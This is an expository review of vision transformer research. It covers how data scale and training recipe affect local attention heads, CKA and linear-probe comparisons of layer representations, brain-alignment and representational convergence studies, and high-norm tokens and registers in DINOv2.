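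### Local heads in models trained only on ImageNet

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2023) measured attention distances in six ViT-B/16 models. One was a supervised model trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and another was CLIP. The other four were self-supervised. DINO and MoCo-v3 learn by comparing different views of an image, while MAE and BEiT learn by filling in hidden patches. According to the paper's supplement, these four learned only from ImageNet-1k images.

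All six models had local heads. Walmer and colleagues examined these heads by centring each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaging the maps over 5,000 images. Some heads attended almost entirely to the patch itself and others to a wider neighbourhood, sometimes stretched along a row or column. "Offset" heads attended to a spot on one side of the patch, such as just above it. Such a head could help a model detect adjacent features in a given arrangement, which a convolution does automatically.

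*Teaching Matters* shows examples of local heads in the first layer of DINO and MAE and in the second layer of MoCo-v3 and BEiT. Raghu and colleagues found none in these layers in their ImageNet-only Large and Huge models. The 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k are therefore enough for a Base model to learn local attention, at least with a self-supervised objective. The supplement extends the survey to 20 models, all of which have offset heads. These models include MAE versions of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, though the printed examples for those two come from layers 7 and 11.

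Evidence on supervised models is less consistent. Gosthipaty and Paul compared average attention distances over 1,000 ImageNet images for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and one trained on ImageNet-1k. They concluded that the larger dataset makes attention more global, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. Both could be true if a larger dataset adds local heads in the first layers and lengthens attention elsewhere. They report only plots and a one-line summary, so the size of the effect is unclear.

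The analysis also covered DeiT, the predecessor of DeiT III, which made ViTs work on ImageNet-1k through strong augmentation. A version distilled from a convolutional teacher had less global attention than the ordinary version. The distilled version may well have inherited the teacher's bias toward nearby pixels. But it also has an extra token with no position in the image, and the code drops that token's share of the attention too, without rescaling the rest, so part of the difference could come from the measurement.

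In *ViT-P*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Raghu and colleagues'. They took ViT-B models pre-trained on datasets of different sizes and fine-tuned each on CIFAR, a set of 50,000 tiny training images. Models with less pre-training data had fewer local heads, and the model pre-trained on ImageNet-1k had none in its first two layers. Longer training didn't change the pattern. Fine-tuning may have altered the heads before the researchers measured them, so this result does not directly contradict the measurements on DINO or MAE.

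### Changing the recipe while keeping the images

Santiago Toledo and Martínez provide the cleanest test of the training recipe. They trained a small ViT (8 layers, about 2.4 million parameters) from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using two recipes with the same architecture and optimiser. The baseline recipe used only random crops and flips. The modern recipe added colour or automatic augmentation, label smoothing (slightly softened labels) and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

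The modern recipe made early attention more local on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the attention distance of the most local head fell from 0.316 to 0.008, on a scale where 1 is the diagonal of the patch grid and uniform attention scores about 0.42. When the recipe's three components were added and removed separately, the most local head scored at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. The other two components had no independent effect.

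Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix rewards a model for recognising an object from part of an image. Global attention may also be less useful when a quarter of the picture comes from another image. The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because every run used the same 40,000 training photographs.

A head with the extreme score of 0.008, however, does not do what an early convolution does. Side-by-side patches are about 0.1 apart on this scale, so the head keeps at least 92% of its weight on the patch itself and passes very little information between patches. The experiment also used a tiny model and tiny images. It shows that augmentation *can* produce local heads, and makes it plausible that the training recipe partly explains why local heads were missing in 2021, but nobody has yet shown this for ViT-L/16 on ImageNet.

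In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-L/16 models on ImageNet-1k alone, using the DINOv3 recipe. One model had all 24 layers throughout training. Others started with four layers and grew by copying four existing layers at a time. All models trained for the same number of steps on the same images. Attention was most local around layer 11 in the fixed-depth model and around layers 3 to 6 in the grown ones.

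A similar experiment with MAE produced a different pattern. The grown model alternated between global and local attention every four layers, matching the number of layers added at each stage, and this cycle persisted after ten times as much training. The depth at which a model attends locally can therefore depend on how it was grown during training, even when the final architecture and data are identical.

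### Adding images while keeping the recipe

Some experiments on very small datasets do show that more data makes attention more local. *GenFormer* (2024) trained DeiT-Tiny on the 100,000 training images of Tiny-ImageNet, with and without another 100,000 images from a generative model. It reports shorter attention distances with the extra images, especially in early layers. In the main experiment, the generator had been trained on the same 100,000 photographs, so the extra images were variations on the originals.

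*Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (2022) compared transformers with and without ImageNet pre-training. Attention progressed from local to global through the layers in the pre-trained models, but was global in every layer without pre-training. ImageNet was therefore large enough to teach local attention in this study, whereas Raghu and colleagues found it too small. Both results fit the view that larger models need more data to learn local attention, and that the amount needed also depends on the training recipe.

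### Whether local attention improves accuracy

To test whether local attention helps, researchers have to impose it. Chen and colleagues did so by adding a penalty to the attention scores, before the softmax, for patches outside a window around the query:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}} + B\right), \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{inside the window} \\ -100 & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

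With a penalty of −100, a distant patch receives practically no attention. Each layer had heads with windows from 3 × 3 patches up to the whole image, and the penalty faded during training so that heads could widen their attention if that helped. After training from scratch on CIFAR-100, the model still had more local heads than an ordinary ViT. The method improved accuracy by up to 4 points, or 7 with a version that applied the same penalty pattern at every location. Even with a penalty that never faded, the model outperformed the ordinary ViT.

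This is better evidence that locality helps than the correlation from 2021, but it comes from 50,000 images. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues claim only that their method does not reduce accuracy. Built-in locality seems to help most when a model has too few examples to learn it.

The DINOv3 experiment on ImageNet also suggests that the timing of local attention matters little for classification. A linear classifier on the fixed-depth model's features reached 83.4%, compared with 83.7% for the best grown model, although local attention began several layers earlier in the grown model. The difference was larger on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel, where the fixed-depth model scored 44.7 and the grown model 45.8. Growth changed much besides attention distance, and the reported error margins come from repeating only the evaluation, not the pre-training.

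### CLIP and the DINO family

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, is the main web-scale model with published attention distances. Walmer and colleagues found local heads in its first layer, as they did in DINO. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) also finds mainly local attention in the lower layers of a CLIP model, with distances that rise with depth.

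The two studies disagree on exactly how attention distance changes across layers. In *Teaching Matters*, average distance starts fairly high in all six Base models and falls around layers 3 to 6. It then rises again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo-v3 models but stays lower in MAE and BEiT. In the supplement, models trained with the same method keep a similar order of local and global layers across model sizes and patch sizes. DINO (1.3 million images) and CLIP (400 million image-text pairs) have more similar profiles than DINO and MAE, which were trained on the same dataset. This suggests that data scale is not the main influence on which layers attend locally.

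Attention distances do not appear to have been published for Meta's released DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' DINOv3 results come from models they trained themselves on ImageNet-1k, so they cannot show the effect of using the same recipe with 1.7 billion images.

### What depends on data and what on the recipe

| Model | Pre-training data | Local heads in the lowest layers | Measured by |
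|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, supervised | JFT-300M | Yes | Raghu and colleagues |
| ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, supervised | ImageNet-1k | No | Raghu and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | ImageNet-1k | Yes | Raghu and colleagues |
| ViT-B, supervised, fine-tuned on CIFAR | ImageNet-1k | No | Chen and colleagues |
| DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | Yes | Walmer and colleagues |
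| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 400 million pairs | Yes | Walmer and colleagues |
| Small ViT without CutMix | CIFAR-100 | No strongly local head | Santiago Toledo and Martínez |
| Small ViT with CutMix | CIFAR-100 | Yes | Santiago Toledo and Martínez |

*"Lowest layers" means the first two, except for the small ViT, where the result is for the most local head.*

More data makes early attention more local when the model is large for its dataset and the training recipe does little to compensate. This part of the 2021 finding holds up, and the experiments on tiny datasets support it. But an objective such as DINO's can produce local heads from ImageNet alone, and on smaller datasets a single augmentation can do the same. The stronger claim, that ImageNet is too small for models to learn local attention, is therefore wrong for Base models. Someone who finds local heads in an ImageNet-trained DINO can reasonably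 expect to find them in CLIP too, but should measure which layers they are in.

The discussion began with large supervised models trained on ImageNet alone, and it is still an open question whether such a model has local heads in its lowest layers when it is trained well. The ViT-L of DeiT III is one such well-trained model. If its lowest layers have local heads, the training recipe was the main reason for their absence in 2021. If they don't, a large supervised model can be accurate without them, which would count against the idea that early local attention is important for strong performance.

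## How layer representations change with more data

Attention distance describes where a head attends, but not what the tokens contain afterwards. Researchers study token contents by comparing the vectors that two layers or two models produce for the same images. The main evidence on data scale comes from two more experiments by Raghu and colleagues, both of which rely on measuring tools with known weaknesses. In one, a model's lower layers needed far fewer training images than its higher layers to resemble the corresponding layers of a model trained on the full dataset. In the other, a simple classifier recognised objects much better from the middle layers of models trained on JFT than from those of models trained on ImageNet.

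### How CKA compares two layers

Comparing layers neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width. CKA (centered kernel alignment) instead compares how two layers arrange a set of images relative to one another. Write one layer's activations as a matrix $X$ with a row for each image, after subtracting each neuron's average over the images. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ then holds one number for every pair of images, which is large when the layer responds strongly to both in the same way. The other layer gives $L = YY^\top$. The usual, linear version of CKA is

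$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two matrices are identical apart from a constant factor, and 0 if the layers vary in entirely unrelated ways.

Take four photographs: a zebra by day, a zebra at dusk, a truck by day and a truck at dusk. Layer A has a single neuron, which gives +1 for zebras and −1 for trucks. Layer B has the same neuron and a second one, which gives +1 by day and −1 at dusk. The averages are already zero, so the matrices are

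$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives 16. The square roots in the denominator are $\sqrt{16} = 4$ and $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{4 \times 5.66} \approx 0.71$$

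Layer B contains everything in layer A, and the score is below 1 only because B also records the light.

If the daylight neuron were three times as strong, giving +3 and −3, the numerator would still be 16, but the second square root would grow to 36.2 and CKA would fall to 0.11. The zebra neuron would be unchanged, so a classifier could separate zebras from trucks just as well as before.

### What CKA misses and what it exaggerates

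By design, the CKA score stays the same if you reorder the neurons, rotate the whole space or multiply all activations by the same number. Stretching a single direction does change the score, which depends mostly on the directions along which the images' activations vary most.

A single image can be enough. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when someone copies a set of $n$ representations and moves one image $x$ further and further away in the copy. The CKA between original and copy approaches

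$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\text{average } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the images vary. With 10,000 images, an $x$ of typical length and $D = 100$, the limit is about 0.001. The two sets agree perfectly on 9,999 images, yet their score is practically zero.

The same theorem covers moving a whole class. If the representations of all zebra images shift further from those of truck images in a suitable direction, the same linear classifier still separates the two classes with the same margin, but CKA drops. Davari and colleagues also raised or lowered networks' CKA values almost at will without substantially changing their behavior.

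CKA can overstate or understate the similarity between representations. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that a few dominant images caused the high similarity between late layers in some very large networks. They also cite a 2021 study in which deleting a layer's low-variance directions barely changed CKA but made linear probes on the layer much less accurate. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) showed that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proved that duplicating features can drive it to zero.

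When a layer has many neurons and the researcher uses few images, the standard formula for centered kernel alignment gives even unrelated layers a positive similarity score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes corrected versions, one of which leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix, where each image is compared with itself. The estimator in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also sets the diagonal to zero, and it works on small batches to save memory.

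Raghu and colleagues used this batch estimator with 10,240 images per score and averaged over 20 repeats. Using a quarter as many images made no noticeable difference. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues likewise found that linear CKA had stabilized by 10,000 images. Random error and small-sample bias are therefore unlikely to explain the 2021 results, but the sensitivity to extreme directions remains a concern.

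### Training on 3%, 10% and 30% of JFT-300M

To isolate the effect of data quantity, Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on 3%, 10% and 30% of JFT-300M, or about 9, 30 and 90 million images. They compared each block (one attention layer with its feed-forward layer) with the block at the same depth in a model trained on all 300 million.

Even in models trained on small subsets of the data, the lower blocks closely resembled the same blocks in the model trained on the full dataset. The paper gives the subset size as 3% in the text but 10% in the figure caption. Higher blocks needed considerably more data to reach a similar level of resemblance, especially in ViT-L/16.

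This is the closest evidence on layer contents to a matched comparison of data quantity, because the models shared an architecture, objective and image source. However, the description does not include how long the subset models were trained, so shorter training could explain some of the difference in the higher blocks.

The comparison also lacks a second run on the full dataset, which would show how much two models differ by chance. These chance differences may be largest in the highest blocks. The evidence for an effect of data is therefore that similarity rises from the smaller subsets to the larger ones.

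CKA's weaknesses also matter more for the higher blocks. A supervised model has to separate its classes by the output, and moving a class further away can lower CKA without affecting a linear classifier. Some of the higher blocks' apparent need for data may therefore reflect how far apart the classes lie. In the lower blocks, the risk is instead that a high CKA score hides differences in directions with little variance.

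The experiment makes it plausible that ImageNet and JFT models have very similar lower layers, but it does not test this, because even the smallest subset was much larger than ImageNet-1k.

A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper gives some indirect support. When Raghu and colleagues adapted JFT-trained models to new tasks, including satellite images and retinal photographs, the first four or five layers changed very little at any model size. Later layers changed more, particularly on the medical and satellite images. The early layers evidently did not need to change much, even for very different images. But fine-tuning starts from the JFT weights, so the experiment cannot show that a model trained from scratch on ImageNet would learn the same early layers.

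### Reading ImageNet classes from the middle layers

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen layer. If the probe can tell zebras from trucks, the layer represents the difference in a way that a weighted sum can detect. Raghu and colleagues trained probes on layers throughout each model, using the average of each layer's tokens and ten ImageNet images per class. They measured the probes' accuracy on ImageNet's validation set.

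Probes on ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 were much more accurate when the models were trained on JFT-300M than when they were trained only on ImageNet, with a gap of about 30 percentage points in the middle layers. This is surprising because the ImageNet-only models had already trained on the images used to fit the probes, with labels for the same 1,000 classes.

Familiarity with the training images may have been a disadvantage. A model that has partly memorised these images can separate their classes more cleanly than those of new images, and a probe fitted to them will then do worse on the validation images. Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoid this problem because neither model was pre-trained on those datasets. The JFT models also did better on these tests, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

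As with attention distance, the comparison varies the images and labels as well as the amount of data, and the ImageNet-only models used early recipes that trained large ViTs badly. So although the 30 points describe those models fairly, they are a poor estimate of the effect of more images on a well-trained ViT.

Even if the gap in readability is real, the models might recognise objects by the same mechanism. The ImageNet model might carry out the same steps a few layers later, in which case the gap would narrow towards the output. The accuracy gap of nearly 11 points between the two versions of ViT-L/16 at the end of the network, after fine-tuning, fits this pattern, although it comes from a different test than the ten-image probe. The class might also be present in the middle layers in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A successful probe shows only that the information is present,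 and the later layers might never use it.

In the same paper, Raghu and colleagues also show that probe accuracy depends heavily on which tokens are probed. They trained two versions of ViT-B/32, one classifying from the CLS token and the other from the average of the patch tokens. The two versions did about equally well when each was probed in the way it was trained. But when they fitted probes to single patch tokens in the last layer, accuracy was roughly 6 to 10% in the CLS version and 57 to 58% in the averaging version. The CLS version scored lower because its training did not require every patch token to encode the class.

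### The same images with a different objective

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet with three different objectives, DINO, MoCo-v3 and MAE. DINO and MoCo-v3, which both learn by matching views of an image, had very similar representations by CKA until the last three blocks. MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, differed from both starting in the early layers. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the layers in the other two models.

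The training objective affected representations more than the architecture did. A ViT and a convolutional network that both learned by matching views had more similar representations than two ViTs, one trained to match views and the other to reconstruct patches.

Linear probes on the last layer reached 77.8% for DINO, 76.3% for MoCo-v3 and 67.7% for MAE. MAE scored lower partly because of how it stored the information. Using a three-layer probe raised its score by 1.3 points, and using a linear probe on all of its layers at once raised it by 2.4. The same changes raised the scores of DINO and MoCo-v3 by at most half a point, and sometimes lowered them slightly.

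A different training objective can therefore produce a ten-point probe gap and low CKA even when the data is the same. Differences of this size between an ImageNet-trained MAE and CLIP are not evidence that CLIP's 400 million images caused them.

### Uniform layers and skip connections

The best-known finding in the 2021 paper is that almost all of a ViT's layers resemble one another, even lower and higher ones. Raghu and colleagues measured this by calculating CKA for every pair of layers within a model. The ResNets fell into distinct stages, with much less similarity between early and late layers. In a comparison across architectures, the lower half of a ResNet's layers matched only about the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the top third of the ViT's layers didn't match any ResNet layers well.

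The paper's heatmaps show ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 trained on JFT-300M, its default dataset. It contains no such heatmap for a model identified as trained only on ImageNet. Readers still often take the finding to be about ImageNet models. Shekhar and colleagues, for example, describe the paper's networks as trained on ImageNet.

The explanation that usually accompanies the heatmaps comes from a different model. Raghu and colleagues measured how much each layer alters a token by comparing the length of the vector carried forward by the skip connection, $z$, with the length of what the layer adds, $f(z)$:

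$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

At a ratio of 10, the vector a layer adds to a token is a tenth as long as the token. In the first half of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the CLS token had high ratios and changed little, while the patch tokens changed considerably. In the second half, the pattern reversed. The ratios were also much higher than in a ResNet, so a ViT passes more of each token along unchanged.

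An appendix shows the same reversal in a ViT-B/32. Under the paper's general rule, this model was trained on JFT-300M, but the caption doesn't include this detail. If it was, the reversal appears with both datasets, although the two models also differ in patch size.

To test whether skip connections cause the uniformity, Raghu and colleagues trained new ViTs without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4%. This is good causal evidence. ImageNet-trained ViTs have the same skip connections, so their layers are probably fairly uniform too.

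Distant layers can have high CKA even when the layers between them change the representation substantially. If the skip connections carry a few very strong directions through the whole network, those directions will dominate the score no matter how much the weaker ones change.

| Result of the 2021 paper | Models | Training data | Shown for both JFT and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform similarity across layers | ViT-B/32, L/16, H/14 | JFT-300M | No |
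| Skip-connection ratios | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | No |
| Same ratios, appendix | ViT-B/32 | Not stated, JFT-300M by default | No |
| Removal of skip connections | Size not stated | Not stated, JFT-300M by default | No |
| Similarity to the fully trained model | ViT-B/32, L/16 | 3% to 100% of JFT-300M | No |
| Mean attention distance | ViT-B/32, L/16, H/14 | Both | Yes |
| Linear probes on each layer | ViT-B, L/16, H/14 | Both | Yes |

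### DINOv3 models compared with the human brain

In a later study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 to separate the effects of model size, training length and image type. Five, ranging from Small to the full 7-billion-parameter model, learned from 1.7 billion everyday images. The other three were Large models that learned from 10 million images each, one from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells.

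The study compared the models with recordings of people looking at photographs, made with functional MRI (eight people) and magnetoencephalography, or MEG (four people). The main measure was an encoding score. A linear model learns to predict brain activity from a network's activations, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the recordings on images it hasn't seen. Unlike CKA, this method can give more or less weight to any direction in the activations, so a single strong direction does not dominate. The score measures whether the network contains the information in the brain recording, but not whether it contains anything else.

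For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. The score reached half its final level after about 2% of training, or some 800 million images processed. Visual areas at the back of the brain reached their halfway point early and prefrontal areas much later. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brain-like high-level representations need considerably more training data. In this analysis, however, they varied the number of training steps for one model trained on one collection. The results therefore show the effect of longer training, but not whether new images were better than repeated ones.

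Model size had a consistent but small effect. The score rose from 0.096 for Small to 0.107 for Giant, which has about 50 times as many parameters. These four models all trained on the same images for the same number of steps. (The 7-billion-parameter model's 0.09, from the separate analysis of training length, is lower than any of them, which the paper does not explain.)

The three models trained on 10 million images had the same architecture and training length, so comparing them isolates the effect of image content. All three became more brain-like during training, and the one trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, even in the earliest visual area. The people in the scanners were also looking at everyday photographs, so this model had the advantage of being tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

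The study also comes close to testing data scale directly. Two of the Large models were trained on everyday images, one on the full set of 1.7 billion and the other on a random 10 million from that set. According to the stated settings, both trained for 5 million steps, but the first used batches of 4,096 images and the second 2,048. The first therefore processed about 20 billion images (12 passes through its data) and the second about 10 billion (1,000 passes). Raugel and colleagues use each model in a different comparison and draw no conclusion from the pair. Retraining the 10-million-image model with batches of 4,096 would give a nearly perfect matched comparison.

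### Whether representations converge as models grow

Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models scale and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, across architectures and even between images and text. In their experiments, the better a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of a set of captions matched vision models' arrangement of the corresponding pictures. If all sufficiently capable models converged in this way, differences in training data would matter less and less.

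*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the evidence for the hypothesis could arise by chance. The uncorrected CKA formula gives wider layers higher scores even if they are unrelated, and the earlier comparison used only 1,024 image-text pairs, with layers that had up to eight times that many dimensions. The usual practice is also to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score because they have more layers to pair.

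As a correction, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the highest score each time. The level that only about 5% of the scores exceed becomes the new zero point $\tau$, and a raw score $s$ above it becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus counts as 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

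Neighbour overlap is a simpler measure, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. It takes the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one model and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten closest in the other model. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours, whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement, or even on the distances between neighbours.

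Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the CKA trend, which would leave open whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in how local the comparison is, so the contrast between them doesn't have to reflect a difference between local and global structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models may share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations without converging on a single underlying reality.

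The 2021 subset experiment largely avoids these objections because it compared each block only with its counterpart of the same width and used an estimator designed to remove small-sample bias. The convergence studies provide little evidence about the number of training images, since the "scale" they examine is mainly the size and ability of the models. The 204 pairs include vision models trained on ImageNet-21k and on web collections, but these belong to separate families that also differ in training objective, and every comparison is with a language model. A trend within the DINOv2 family shows what happens as the network grows, since its members share the same 142 million training images.

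## High-norm tokens and the readability of attention maps

Attention maps are the clearest case of a finding that did not carry over from an ImageNet model to its successor. In DINO, trained on ImageNet without labels, the last layer's attention maps tend to outline the main object in a photograph. In DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, the same maps have bright spots scattered over the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to a small share of patch tokens with unusually long vectors, called high-norm tokens. Later evidence points more towards model size, training objective and training length than towards the larger dataset, though nobody has isolated the cause.

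### How LOST finds objects

An attention map shows how much weight the CLS token gives to each patch, usually as an average over the heads of the last layer. DINO's last layer followed objects so closely that other researchers used it to find objects without any labelled examples. One such method is LOST, published in 2021. It takes one vector per patch from an attention layer, for example the key, and works in four steps:

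1. It calculates the similarity of every pair of patches and counts, for each patch, how many others have a positive similarity to it.
2. It picks the patch with the lowest count as the seed. Background usually covers much of a photograph and looks alike throughout, so a patch that resembles few others probably belongs to an object.
3. It adds other low-count patches that resemble the seed, then marks every patch that resembles this group on average.
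4. It draws a box around the connected marked region that contains the seed.

The usual score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the box and a real object overlap by more than half of the area they cover together. On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST scored 61.9% with DINO and 35.3% with a DINOv2 model. A background patch with an abnormal vector may also resemble few other patches, in which case LOST starts from the wrong place.

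### What Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues measured the length (norm) of every patch token at the output of DINOv2's 1.1-billion-parameter model, ViT-g. Most norms were between 0 and 100, with a separate group far above. They chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, which classed 2.37% of tokens as high-norm. A DINO ViT-B/16 had no separate high-norm group.

The high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after about a third of training. Of six model sizes from Tiny to giant, only the largest three (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

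High-norm tokens mostly replace patches that the model can do without. Before the first layer, the affected patches were very similar to their four neighbours, as patches of plain sky are. They were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background. In the official DINOv2 model, their positions also formed vertical stripes, which matched a flaw in how the training code resized position embeddings. The stripes disappeared when Darcet and colleagues corrected the resizing in their own models, so the flaw partly determined where the tokens appeared.

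To find out what these tokens contain, they fitted linear probes to single tokens.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
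| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token has lost much of the information about its own patch, yet it often identifies the subject of the picture almost as well as the CLS token does. Its advantage over an ordinary patch token is largest for aircraft and cars, where one patch rarely shows enough to tell two aircraft or car models apart, and is only three points on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process image-wide information.

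### Registers

If the model needs somewhere to store image-wide information, a designer can add tokens called registers to hold it. A register is an extra input token that belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image, like the CLS token. The model discards its registers at the output. Adding four registers increases computation by less than 2%.

Darcet and colleagues trained a DINOv2 ViT-L, a supervised DeiT-III ViT-B and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, each with and without registers. Adding registers eliminated high-norm patches in all three. In a separate test that varied the number of registers, one was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2.

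The registers also took over the information that high-norm patches had held. A probe on high-norm patches identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy in a DINOv2 model without registers, and a probe on the register reached 71.1% in a model with one. Accuracy on ordinary patches barely changed, from 15.5% without registers to 14.5% with one.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
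| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |

*LOST scores (CorLoc, in percent) without registers (left of each arrow) and with them (right).*

OpenCLIP's scores fell slightly, by up to three points. For this model, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors, and the artifacts were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values. Removing the artifacts could therefore do little to improve LOST's results, but this doesn't explain why the scores fell.

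DINOv2 recovered most of its lost performance, but its 55.4% on VOC 2007 is still below DINO's 61.9%. High-norm tokens therefore account for much of the difference between the two models, but probably not all of it.

### Whether more data causes high-norm tokens

DINO and DINOv2 differ in much besides their data, and Darcet and colleagues wrote that they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the artifacts. But the artifacts do not require a collection of 142 million images. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 and DeiT-III models on ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million images, and both developed high-norm tokens without registers.

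LOST scores from a later paper suggest that increasing the training set from 14 million to 142 million images makes little difference. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) ran LOST on Meta's released DINOv2 ViT-L, which was trained on LVD-142M. It scored 32.2% on VOC 2007 without registers and 56.2% with them, compared with 35.3% and 55.4% for the models trained on ImageNet-22k. The comparison is imperfect because Jiang and colleagues searched more layers and vector types for the best score, and Meta distilled its ViT-L from a larger model. Still, scores differed by at most about three points between the two datasets, while registers added at least 20.

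The training objective has a clearer influence. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had artifacts at Base size, where DINOv2 had none. An MAE ViT-Large, trained to reconstruct hidden patches, also had none. Darcet and colleagues suggest that MAE lacks them because its loss applies only to individual patches and never requires the model to summarise the whole image.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated many of these measurements on downloaded models, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs to measure the norms. They found high-norm tokens in small models too, including DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base. OpenCLIP Base had at least as many as OpenCLIP Huge. DINOv2 Base had none, and neither does DINO Base, although DINOv2 learned from about a hundred times as many images. This is strong evidence against the idea that more data is sufficient to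 produce high-norm tokens, with the reservation that Meta distilled DINOv2 Base as well.

High-norm tokens were less distinct in DeiT-III Small than in OpenCLIP Base. Its token norms formed one broad group between about 200 and 900, with a tail up to 1,400, and the appendix describes the effect as visual noise more than clear artifacts. In OpenCLIP Base, the high-norm tokens formed a separate group, as in DINOv2's ViT-g.

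For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the top 2% of each model's tokens as outliers, so some tokens get the label even in a model with no separate group of outliers. In DINOv2 Small, which has no artifacts and so serves as a control, a probe for the ImageNet class did about equally well on outliers (57.0%) and ordinary patches (55.6%). The probe did clearly better on outliers in OpenCLIP Base (69.5% against 59.2%) and DeiT-III Medium (79.0% against 69.2%), which supports the finding that these tokens hold image-wide information.

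The loss of position information is less consistent across models. In DINOv2's ViT-g, the position probe was right for 45.5% of ordinary patches and 7.6% of outliers. In OpenCLIP Base, it was right for only 6.8% of ordinary patches and 8.2% of outliers, though its average error was larger on outliers.

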